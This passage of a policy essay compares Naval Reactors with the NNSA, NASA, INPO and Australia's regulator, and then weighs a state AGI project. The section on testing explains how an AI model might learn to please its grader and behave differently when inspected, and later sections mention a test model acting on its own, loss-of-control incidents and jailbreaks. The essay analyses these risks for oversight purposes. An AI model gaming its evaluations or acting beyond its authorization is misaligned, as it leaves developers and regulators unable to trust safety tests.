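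Rudman still wanted more insulation because he feared that the current secretary's reforms "could easily evaporate" under the next one. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats noted that an earlier administration had set up an independent office to assess security and the next had undone it, but they doubted that a separate agency was the answer.

Naval Reactors played a smaller part in the new agency's design than one might expect. Happer (1999) named it in testimony to Congress as one precedent for a semi-autonomous agency, but the Rudman panel's examples were the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The panel was more interested in preserving Naval Reactors than in copying it. *Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman* (2000) quotes Rudman telling senators that Naval Reactors should join the new agency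 but keep its structure and its director's two jobs.

Its proposals were still quite similar to the naval charter. It recommended a law that only Congress could change, few political appointees, a short chain of command, and a fixed term of at least five years for the agency's head that did not line up with changes of administration.

Congress created the semi-autonomous NNSA that October, but left out the fixed term. A year later, Congress gave the first administrator, General John Gordon, a three-year term and protection from removal without cause. Gordon left after two years for a White House post, and his successors got no fixed term.

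They also had no second department to back them. In January 2007 Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman forced out the administrator, Linton Brooks, over security failures at Los Alamos. In November 2020 Energy Secretary Dan Brouillette pushed out Lisa Gordon-Hagerty after they fought over the agency's budget. Neither secretary could have removed the director of Naval Reactors without the agreement of the secretary of the Navy. Brooks's removal may have been justified, but an administrator whom the energy secretary can force out alone has good reason to avoid a fight with the secretary.

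The department resisted the new law from the start. Its plan for the NNSA gave several of the agency's senior posts to people who already held the same jobs in the department, including the heads of security and counterintelligence and the general counsel. A panel of the House Armed Services Committee objected in *Department of Energy National Nuclear Security Administration Implementation Plan* (2000) that this undermined the agency's independence and broke the law. Rickover had held two jobs at once to get around two bureaucracies, but the department was using dual posts to keep control of its new agency. Congress ended the practice that autumn by refusing to pay anyone who held posts both inside and outside the NNSA.

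The new agency also inherited a very different organization from Rickover's. Paul Light of the Brookings Institution, in a column reprinted in the Congressional Record (1999), counted 18 layers of management at the top of the department in 1998, up from 10 at its founding. The department's Albuquerque office alone, which oversaw two of the three weapons laboratories and several other contractors, had about 1,300 federal staff. Naval Reactors had 201 people on the department's payroll in 2000, according to Bowman. The offices did different work, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But the weapons laboratories had to satisfy many more officials, and the Rudman panel heard repeatedly that the officials' instructions conflicted.

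### The verdict on the NNSA

In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which stores much of the country's weapons-grade uranium. They reached the storage building and painted slogans on it before a guard confronted them. Congress responded by asking a panel of 12 experts to examine the whole National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that oversees the plant. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Admiral Richard Mies, a retired submariner, led the panel.

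Augustine had also helped investigate the break-in. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel on the Governance of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2015), he told a congressional hearing in March 2014 that the intruders had gone to jail and the contractor had lost its contract. He said that, as far as he could find out, the government officials responsible had at worst been moved to other jobs at the same level.

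In its interim findings, the panel concluded that the NNSA "experiment" had failed. The agency had lost the trust of its main customer, the Department of Defense, which no longer believed it could deliver weapons or buildings on time and within budget. The two departments had agreed on a long-term plan for the country's warheads, but within a month the NNSA announced that it could not carry it out. More than half of the agency's buildings were over 40 years old. Mies complained that too many people could stop essential work, while those responsible for the work often had their decisions ignored or overturned.

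At the NNSA, overlapping staffs in the agency and the Department of Energy could each delay work, and it was often unclear who had final authority. Many people can stop work at Naval Reactors too, but the director makes the final decision.

The same panel called Naval Reactors' performance world-class. This is useful evidence because the naval program had been inside the NNSA for 14 years, under the same administrators and energy secretaries. Augustine and Mies's *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* lists Admiral Kirkland Donald, a former director of Naval Reactors, as a member, so the panel was not a neutral judge of the naval program. But the harsh view of the NNSA was common in both parties. At a later hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE for the 21st Century* (2017), a senior Democrat endorsed that view and recalled that a Republican chairman had called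 the agency "a management experiment gone wrong".

The NNSA's new administrator, Frank Klotz, categorically rejected the finding, according to ExchangeMonitor's *New NNSA Admin. Disagrees With Suggestion That Agency is 'Failed Experiment'* (2014). The panel also acknowledged that the weapons laboratories had kept the arsenal reliable without nuclear tests, which was a considerable scientific achievement.

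The panel's final report at the end of 2014 recommended putting the agency fully back into the Department of Energy, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Augustine Confident in NNSA Governance Panel Recommendations* (2014). Fifteen years earlier, Rudman had concluded that the laboratories needed to be separated from the department. Augustine and Mies thought that partial separation had produced two sets of officials doing the same work. Both men stressed that the main problem was culture, which Augustine said nobody could legislate.

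Congress left the NNSA where it was. A later panel, which the National Academies helped organize, followed the reforms from 2016 to 2020 and found that relations between the agency and its laboratories had improved. The panel recommended a fixed term for the administrator and fewer posts that need Senate approval, Leone reported in Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. The administrator still has no fixed term, and the agency's projects remain troubled. The NNSA had promised a new uranium plant at Y-12 for $6.5 billion by 2025, but now expects to spend more than $10 billion and finish in the 2030s.

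Legal protection may still be useful. The NNSA's head never got the naval director's long term or a position in a second department. The agency also had a harder job, because the Navy always wanted its submarines, while the weapons complex lost much of its purpose, and its leaders' attention, when the Cold War ended. But the NNSA shows that a statute can separate an agency from its department on paper without giving it good managers or staff who know the work.

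### NASA and technical authority

The Rudman panel suggested NASA as a model for a fully independent weapons agency. The panel praised NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, for staying seven years, and was told that he hardly ever gave a speech without emphasizing safety. Less than four years later, on February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas, killing its crew of seven. Investigators traced part of the problem to staff cuts and schedule pressure that had built up under Goldin, despite his long tenure and his speeches about safety.

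A piece of insulating foam had come off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the left wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had gradually begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. NASA's study of the Navy's methods had begun too late to affect any of this.

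The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had 13 members and was led by retired Admiral Harold Gehman. According to its *Executive Summary*, the members and their staff examined over 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews. Defense Daily pointed out that six of the 22 experts supporting the board had worked on nuclear submarines, and wondered whether they had enough experience investigating accidents.

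The board compared NASA with Naval Reactors, with the Navy's SUBSAFE certification program, and with a nonprofit company that checks rockets for the Air Force. Its main objection was that the shuttle's program manager was responsible for cost and schedule and could also waive technical requirements. The shuttle had about 4,200 parts whose failure could destroy it, and more than 3,200 of them were flying under waivers. NASA's safety offices got much of their money from the programs they were supposed to check.

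The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* recommended an independent technical authority that would set requirements and alone could waive them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The report warned that the changes would be difficult and would meet resistance within NASA.

NASA's arrangement resembles SUBSAFE much more than Naval Reactors, although people often call it the Navy's model. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress that he held authority over SUBSAFE's technical requirements as the Navy's chief ship-design engineer (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). Other officers managed the building of the submarines. NASA copied this separation of powers, which Naval Reactors avoids. That was probably sensible, because NASA could not easily find a Rickover or put one person in charge of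 everything for eight years.

Some members of Congress doubted NASA would change. At the hearing where Sullivan testified, Representative Nick Smith complained that the agency seemed to be planning to return to "business as usual", according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

NASA set up the new authority before the shuttle flew again. Its chief engineer issued warrants to named experts, each responsible for a system or a technical field, and paid them from a separate budget. NASA and the Navy also took part in each other's safety audits, SpaceNews reported. But a new administrator, Michael Griffin, arrived in April 2005 and replaced the warrants within about a year. He gave the authority to the engineering departments at NASA's centers, which had far more engineers than there were warrant holders. Engineers there could still appeal a project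 manager's decision, up to the administrator. However, the new arrangement was less independent, because the head of a center also wants the center's projects to go well.

Griffin could do this because the technical authority existed only in NASA's own rules. Moving the naval director's authority would take an act of Congress.

The system was tested in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident. Chief engineer Christopher Scolese, who had worked for Rickover as a young man, recommended against launching because foam might still come off one part of the tank. So did the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor. Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. Both accepted his decision because the crew could wait in the space station for rescue if foam damaged the shuttle, and the flight went well. Before Columbia, engineers' worries had barely reached senior managers. This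 time two senior officials formally objected and explained why, but the decision still belonged to a political appointee who was trying to finish the station before the shuttle retired.

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing a crew. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights safely even if nothing had improved. NASA also inspected each shuttle in orbit after 2003, which may have helped more than the reorganization.

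Later assessments have been mixed. In June 2024 several thrusters failed as Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station. After long arguments, NASA took the cautious option and brought the capsule back empty, which embarrassed an important contractor. But in February 2026 NASA published an investigation that blamed poor leadership and decisions, as well as the hardware, for putting the crew at risk. It also, almost two years late, put the flight in its most serious category of mishap.

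In July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees signed a protest called the Voyager Declaration. They objected to changes in the technical authority for any reason other than safety, and warned that a culture of silence was returning. The new Trump administration was cutting NASA's staff at the time, and about a fifth of the workforce agreed to leave that year. The signers were a small minority and opposed many of the administration's policies, so their letter is not a neutral survey. Still, they were worried about the same weakness that Griffin's changes had exposed, which is that an administration can weaken NASA's technical authority without a new law.

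### Nuclear power and the inspectors

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency pumps, which led to the meltdown. The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. Operators there caught it in time, but nobody made sure the warning reached Three Mile Island. The Navy would have sent a report to every ship with similar equipment.

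The power companies feared that another accident anywhere in the country would finish them all. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Its first president was Vice Admiral Eugene Wilkinson, the first captain of Nautilus. His successor, Zack Pate, another former submarine captain who had worked for Rickover, stayed for about 14 years. Many of their staff also came from the nuclear Navy.

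Joseph Rees, a political scientist, described how they worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Many utility executives had come up through coal plants, where it often made sense to run a machine until it broke. Wilkinson and Pate wanted them to think more like submariners and fix small faults early. INPO set training standards and accredited the utilities' courses. It also collected fault reports from every plant and told the others what to look for.

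About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends a couple of weeks at each plant. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, interview managers, and read records. A shift supervisor from a good plant can often tell quickly whether another control room is well run. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. At a private annual meeting, the heads of all the companies hear how everyone did, which can be very unpleasant for those with the worst grades.

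INPO lacks most of the director's formal power. It owns no reactors, designs nothing and cannot order a plant to shut down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a shutdown, and Rees thought INPO's influence depended on companies knowing this.

The other pressure is financial, and the Navy has nothing like it. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the power companies, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers a plant's INPO grade when it sets the premium. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance, so a company cannot realistically leave INPO. A higher premium will usually get a private company's attention, even though the company may ignore an admiral's advice about excellence.

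INPO's persuasion worked at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania only after the regulator had closed the plant and the scandal had become public. INPO had criticized the plant's managers privately for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan in a letter to its board, which helped to bring down the chairman and the president early in 1988.

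### Did INPO make the plants safer?

American reactors performed much better after INPO's founding. In 1980 the typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times because something had gone wrong. By 1990 the typical number was one or two, and since the late 1990s it has been zero. Workers' combined radiation dose averaged nearly 800 rem per reactor in 1980 and is now below 100. Reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990, 88 percent in 2000 and more than 90 percent in most years since. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

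It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC ordered expensive changes to plants and training after 1979, and later introduced stricter maintenance rules. Some of the worst plants closed. In the late 1990s several states let companies sell electricity at market prices, which made every lost day of operation more costly. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that selling plants to independent companies and consolidating their ownership raised their output by about 10 percent. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not decline at the plants that were sold, and may have improved.

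Output rose by only two percentage points between 1980 and 1985, although INPO was already inspecting every plant. Automatic shutdowns and doses, which INPO had given a lot of attention, fell much earlier. This timing suggests that INPO's inspections and training helped reduce faults in the 1980s, while market prices probably explain more of the later rise in output. But the NRC also wanted fewer shutdowns, and every American plant belonged to INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it to compare them with.

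Most before-and-after comparisons of this kind can also mislead, because organizations adopt reforms after disasters. Disasters are rare, so the following years will usually look better even if the reforms do nothing. The falling number of shutdowns is better evidence than the lack of another meltdown because shutdowns were common enough to show a trend.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining was still holding back the cooling water. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had visited the plant during the years it was leaking. Managers had put off inspections and cleaning to keep the plant running, and the reviewers had relied too much on its good reputation.

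The public cannot read INPO's reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold the reports it had received voluntarily, because companies might otherwise stop supplying them. This is a reasonable trade if secrecy makes people more honest with the inspectors, but outsiders have to trust the people who wrote the reports, as they do with the Navy's incident reports.

After Chernobyl, the industry founded a similar body for the rest of the world, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. It usually had no link to insurance and less support from strict regulators. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant was a member when a tsunami destroyed the plant in 2011. The association's reviewers had focused on how well people ran plants and had not examined whether the plant's design could survive a large tsunami. Even a submarine culture of careful operation would not have saved Fukushima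 unless someone had also moved the backup generators to higher ground. The association has since added parts of plant design to its reviews.

### Australia's separate regulator

Australia is copying the naval program more directly, but it has decided that the people who run the reactors should not also regulate them. Under the AUKUS agreement of 2021, it plans to buy at least three American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s and later to build a new class designed with Britain. The reactors will arrive as sealed units that never need refueling. Australian officers and sailors have trained at the American schools in Charleston since 2023, and have also served on American submarines.

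A 2024 law created the Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator, which opened in November 2025. Australia's navy, its submarine agency and their contractors need licenses from the regulator, whose inspectors are outside the military chain of command.

Critics say that Australia has not made its regulator independent enough. The regulator answers to the defense minister, who also wants the submarines to go to sea and can direct it on national security grounds. Some critics wanted the civilian radiation agency, which reports to the health minister, to regulate the submarines instead.

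A shortage of expertise may be a bigger difficulty. Australia has never had a nuclear power station, so the navy, the shipyard and the regulator must all recruit from the same very small group. For years they will depend on American and British advice, including about reactors whose designs they do not control. As of 2026 the regulator has no Australian nuclear-powered submarine to inspect. Its first serious work will be at a base near Perth, where American and British submarines are due to begin long rotations in 2027.

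### What the cases share

None of these organizations gave one person the director's combination of powers. The NNSA's administrator could not rely on a second department, NASA and Australia deliberately separated technical authority from delivering the product, and INPO has no authority over the plants. Public evidence from these cases therefore cannot show whether the full combination would work elsewhere. It does suggest that separate review can be useful without that combination, as long as the reviewers know the work and somebody has to respond to them.

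INPO is probably the most successful of the three American cases, and the only one that started with a new staff. Wilkinson could hire people who already shared his standards, much as Rickover had. The NNSA and NASA's technical authority had to work through large organizations with established habits and staff who had seen earlier reforms come and go. INPO still had to change the culture of the power companies, which took most of a decade even with support from insurers and a regulator.

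INPO is also the best protected from changes of government, although no law protects its leaders. The power companies pay for it and choose its president, so a new administration has nobody there to replace. But this means that the companies INPO criticizes also control its budget. They have supported a strict inspector because an accident at one company would hurt the others. If they stopped believing that, they could weaken INPO themselves.

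## How does building AGI differ from running naval reactors?

As of early December 2026, the US government has not announced a state AGI project. Several people have proposed or predicted one, and officials often compare AI with the Manhattan Project. But private companies still decide what to build, and the government mostly helps them.

### Proposals for a state project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) quotes this recommendation and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" a few months later. The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, which would have kept the work in private hands rather than creating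 a new Los Alamos.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further that June in *The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, predicting some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture that would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. One of his main reasons was that he thought no private company could stop China from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough computers run it. He also thought that AI much smarter than people would be too powerful for one chief executive to command, and that competing companies would struggle to slow down for safety.

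Aschenbrenner imagines leaders who see ambiguous signs that their next model may be unsafe and must decide whether to delay training by three months, while intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He thinks a government would take that decision more seriously than a startup would, but he isn't confident that the government would handle it well. He is right to be cautious, since the same government ran both Rickover's reactors and SL-1. Up to two years remain in the period his forecast covers.

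*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that a secret military project is the wrong model for building AGI, and proposes the Apollo program, which was public and civilian, as a better one. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of the American economy a year. That share would be roughly $100 billion today, nearly 50 times what the Energy Department spends on naval reactors. Chessen and Martell would spread the money over AGI, safety research, power plants, education and health care. They argue that AGI will be useful in countless fields and isn't a single "wonder weapon", and that secrecy would concentrate power and make the public distrust AI. They also fear a race that China could win, because it builds power plants much faster.

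But Apollo was also a race, and being open and civilian didn't protect it from deadline pressure. Three astronauts died in a fire on the launch pad in 1967, after NASA and its contractor had hurried their spacecraft.

Opinions on government control of AI don't divide neatly by party. On the left, Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't own. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) complains that Republicans who used to attack socialism are now giving the government stakes in private companies. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer opposes both government control and government ownership, and notes that every big advance in communications has brought similar demands.

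Owning a company is different from controlling its technical decisions. The director of Naval Reactors owns no part of a shipyard but can reject one of its valves. A government could own shares in an AI company and still have nobody who can block a training run.

### What the government is doing instead

The closest thing to a federal AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The mission had 297 projects in its first year. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 awards worth $159 million for work on subjects such as fusion, geothermal energy, enzymes and particle accelerators. These projects use AI to do science and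 aren't attempts to build AGI.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces a September order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so a federal program with "super intelligence" in its name may involve ordinary AI.

In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a report on AI's risks and plans a system for companies to report incidents. Its first meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules.

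The task force builds on an accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September and that Trump has called "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said that day that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that the industry can regulate itself effectively if the government is closely involved. He may be right, but the next president could drop a moral promise and a task force much more easily than a charter that only Congress can change.

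Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would do nearly the opposite of a state AGI project. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. That Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce the bill.

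### Calculating what is safe

The first difficulty in running a state AGI project like Naval Reactors is that reactor engineers can calculate many of their safety limits, while AI developers can't.

In a reactor, each generation of neutrons causes the fissions that release the next. Engineers call the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the one before it k, and at steady power k = 1. Most neutrons come out of a splitting atom almost instantly, but with uranium-235 about 0.65 percent arrive later, typically after several seconds. As long as k stays below about 1.0065, the reaction can't grow without these late neutrons, so power rises slowly enough for operators and machinery to respond. Above that level, power can multiply within milliseconds, as it did at SL-1. Engineers can work out how much each control rod changes k and design a reactor so that pulling out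 one rod can't push k past the limit. They already knew the physics needed to do this when the Army built SL-1.

In 1948 nobody could calculate from physics how metals would behave after years in hot, radioactive water, so Rickover's engineers had to test them. Where the engineers were unsure, they added a safety margin. They could do this because they knew which quantities to limit, such as the temperature of the fuel.

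AI developers do have some useful formulas. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that a language model's average error in predicting text, L, roughly follows

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E, A and B are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. A developer can use this to predict the error of a much larger model before paying to train it. But nothing in the formula corresponds to deceiving a user or helping to make a biological weapon, so nobody can use it to find a size below which a model is safe.

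Developers therefore have to train a model first and test it afterward. The 3/N rule that limits what the Navy can learn from its clean record applies here too. If a model passes a million tests without a dangerous failure, its failure rate could still plausibly be three in a million. At that rate, a service that handled a billion requests a day would fail 3,000 times a day. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, but some users will deliberately look for requests that the testers missed.

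Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, would say this puts too much weight on the model. They argue that accidents come from the way machines, people and incentives interact, and can happen even when every part works as intended. Boeing, for example, told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker. But it worked differently in the 737 MAX, Boeing didn't tell pilots about important differences, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues think that AI is much less novel than many AI safety researchers assume and that engineers can study its risks with methods from aviation and nuclear power.

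An AI developer can adopt good organizational habits, such as stopping managers from ignoring bad news, without a theory of neural networks. But Naval Reactors has both good habits and a well-understood machine, and it's hard to say how far the habits alone would get an AI developer.

### Decades and months

The Navy has kept to water-cooled reactors since the 1950s, so an engineer can spend a whole career on successive versions of the same basic design. Leading AI models change much faster. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A training course as long as the five-year one at Naval Reactors would outlast several generations of leading models.

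This makes experience less useful in building AGI. When a reactor runs safely for a year, engineers learn something about the next one, because the two are similar. A safe year with one AI model is weaker evidence about its successor, especially if the successor can do things the old model couldn't.

Unlike a naval reactor, AI may also speed up its own development. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a special committee of both houses of Congress because of the danger from automated AI research, in which AI systems help create better ones.

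Models are also easy to copy, and every copy has the same flaws, whereas a bad weld affects only one ship. But a developer can often replace a faulty model everywhere within hours, while the Navy may wait years for a dry dock. The developer loses that advantage if someone steals the weights, because it can't update or switch off a stolen copy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites Sastry and colleagues, who found no direct nuclear parallel to this danger.

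### Testing something that can learn the test

A reactor pump runs the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but AI developers can't assume this about a model. They train models by rewarding answers that a person or another program rates highly, so a model can end up doing whatever earns a high rating instead of what its developers wanted.

Developers could test for this by teaching a model that its grader rewards one thing while its users want another, then observing which it does. They could repeat the test on versions from different stages of training. If later versions more often did what the grader rewards, the training would probably be the cause.

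Inspections would be much less useful if a model tailored its behavior to its grader, because it might score well only by having learned what inspectors like. The developer could then release a dangerous model while sincerely believing it was safe.

Volkswagen fooled inspectors with software that recognized an emissions test and cleaned up a diesel car's exhaust until the test was over. Its engineers did this on purpose, and investigators could eventually find the code. But an AI model could learn to please its grader without anyone intending it, and no single line of code would contain the behavior.

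An AI model is better compared to a reactor's crew than to the reactor. The Navy learned of the exam cheating at Charleston only because one sailor reported it. Copies of the same model share the same training, so a developer can't count on one of them to report the others. But developers can put a model through the same situation thousands of times with small changes, and they can look for signs of deception in its internal calculations. The Navy can't do either with a sailor, though neither method is reliable yet.

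### Who has the expertise

When Rickover started, the government had a legal monopoly on nuclear fuel, and much of the knowledge came from its own wartime laboratories. Westinghouse had no reactor business to protect. The Navy was the only customer for submarine reactors, owned the finished ships and could give orders to the people who ran them.

Companies employ most of the experts in AI and own the leading models. They gave the Genesis Mission's consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*), about 15 times the value of the awards the Department of Energy announced the same day. The donors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, all of which a state AGI project would probably have to hire, buy out or supervise.

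A joint venture like Aschenbrenner's would give the government access to these experts but not the ability to judge their work. Naval Reactors can oversee its contractors because it has hundreds of engineers of its own. The government would struggle to hire their equivalents in AI, since leading researchers can earn millions of dollars a year.

The companies also have a huge number of customers besides the government. Naval operators spend almost a year in school before they go to sea, but anyone can use a public AI model without training. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a widely useful technology. A state AGI project could prevent untrained public use by keeping its models secret, but private companies would presumably continue releasing theirs unless the government stopped them.

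### What counts as an accident

Engineers broadly agree on what a reactor accident is, and they can measure even tiny amounts of radioactivity. AI has no such agreed definition.

Stan reports that the task force's first case involved a test model at Anthropic that submitted visa applications. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) describes the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI over what the state counts as 80 loss-of-control incidents, including a July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach sounds serious by any standard. The visa applications may have hurt nobody, but a naval inspector would probably still want a report on them.

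The government's planned reporting system would cover breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, which don't all have the same cause. In a hack, an outsider breaks into a company; in a jailbreak, a user talks a model into ignoring its rules; and in the visa case, the model itself did something it shouldn't have. A single count of these incidents would be a poor measure of whether AI was getting safer.

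AI can cause harm while appearing to work perfectly. Kroll and colleagues describe an AI system that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on others with the same illnesses, so the system underestimated how sick Black patients were. Nothing signalled a fault, because the system was predicting costs as its designers had intended.

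Safety engineers normally begin by listing the losses they want to prevent. Until AI developers and the government agree on such a list, a state AGI project couldn't match the Navy's claim of 7,600 reactor-years without an accident, because it could claim a clean record only by choosing its own definition of an accident. The Navy has had a little freedom to define the term too, since neither the loss of the submarine Thresher nor that of Scorpion counts as a reactor accident.

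### What the two have in common

The worst failures in both fields would be rare and extremely serious, so people can't learn to prevent them by trial and error. Both fields also involve military secrets and a powerful rival. The Navy had to keep ahead of Soviet submarines, and *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a federal website, describes the country as in a race that "we intend to win".

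Secrecy may help less than its supporters hope. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. He expects AI secrets to leak at a similar rate, which would leave a leading project little time for any safety work it had put off until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in the review, add that secrecy makes an organization worse at thinking through its decisions. The naval program deals with this partly by encouraging arguments among people with clearance.

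Competition can make safety research dangerous. Stafford and colleagues, whose model Hatz also describes, found that investment in safety can encourage competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Races between closely matched rivals are particularly risky. The Navy never faced quite this problem, because the Soviet Union couldn't win by launching a submarine a few months earlier.

The strongest similarity is probably the pressure to deliver. The submarine Scorpion went back to sea with some of its safety work postponed, and Kroll and colleagues list constant rushing among the habits that lead to disasters. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety findings is some evidence that AI companies can resist this pressure.

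This is better evidence than a promise, because OpenAI gave up a product launch while competitors were releasing models. But the company set the standard and judged the result itself, and it could loosen the standard next time without outside approval.

Stopping a release also leaves the model running inside the company. A new reactor does very little until someone starts it, which is why the director personally approves each startup. An AI model can cause trouble well before its release. Anthropic's visa applications came from a test model, and California's lawsuit concerns how OpenAI tested its agents. The closest equivalent to starting a reactor is probably the first time a company lets a new model act on its own, usually months before the public hears of it.

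### Are nuclear analogies worth using?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. The case for the comparison is mainly that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. Few other technologies that could do so much harm have a history researchers can study.

The critics Hatz cites object that AI is useful throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has one purpose. They also argue that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead the work, and that progress is fast and unpredictable. They add that governments disagree about the danger of AI, while nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do after Hiroshima. Some scholars in the review also argue that nobody can check what a different policy would have achieved, because history happened only once.

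Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful even when the two things are quite different. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, make radical ideas seem worth discussing, or help people identify what won't work. For example, many of the works Hatz reviews conclude that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would struggle, partly because inspectors can't track software as they track uranium.

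This is a reasonable defense, but it means the analogy can almost never fail, since a bad match also counts as a lesson. The defense also works better for scholars than for politicians, because a scholar who studies the Manhattan Project may conclude that its security was poor, while an energy secretary who announces a second Manhattan Project is mostly telling people to hurry.

The works on domestic safety rules are the most relevant to a state AGI project, and Hatz finds them fairly optimistic. They recommend that developers, in advance, prove their risks are below a set level and decide which incidents they must report. Several also call for a single outside body with the power to inspect. Their main American models are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulate machines that other organizations build and run. Naval Reactors is a different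 kind of precedent because the same office designs the reactor, sets its safety rules and is responsible for getting it to sea.

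## Which features could a state AGI project adopt?

War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* already proposed an equivalent of Naval Reactors, Rickover's organization, to oversee the Navy's own work on AI. A state AGI project would have a harder job, and it could not adopt the whole naval program at once. Reagan settled the director's legal position by signing an executive order, but it took decades to train the staff who make that position useful.

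### Rules that Congress could enact at once

A president could set the project's rules by executive order, and Congress could then order them to stay in force until changed by law, as it did for the Navy. Congress could add such a provision to an existing AI proposal. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in June 2026 when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act.

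The naval charter recorded practices that had already worked for three decades, whereas an AGI charter would be based on guesses about what will work. The AGI charter should therefore specify who decides and let them set the numerical limits, as the naval charter does for radiation. A limit written into law as a test score or an amount of computing would probably be out of date within two years.

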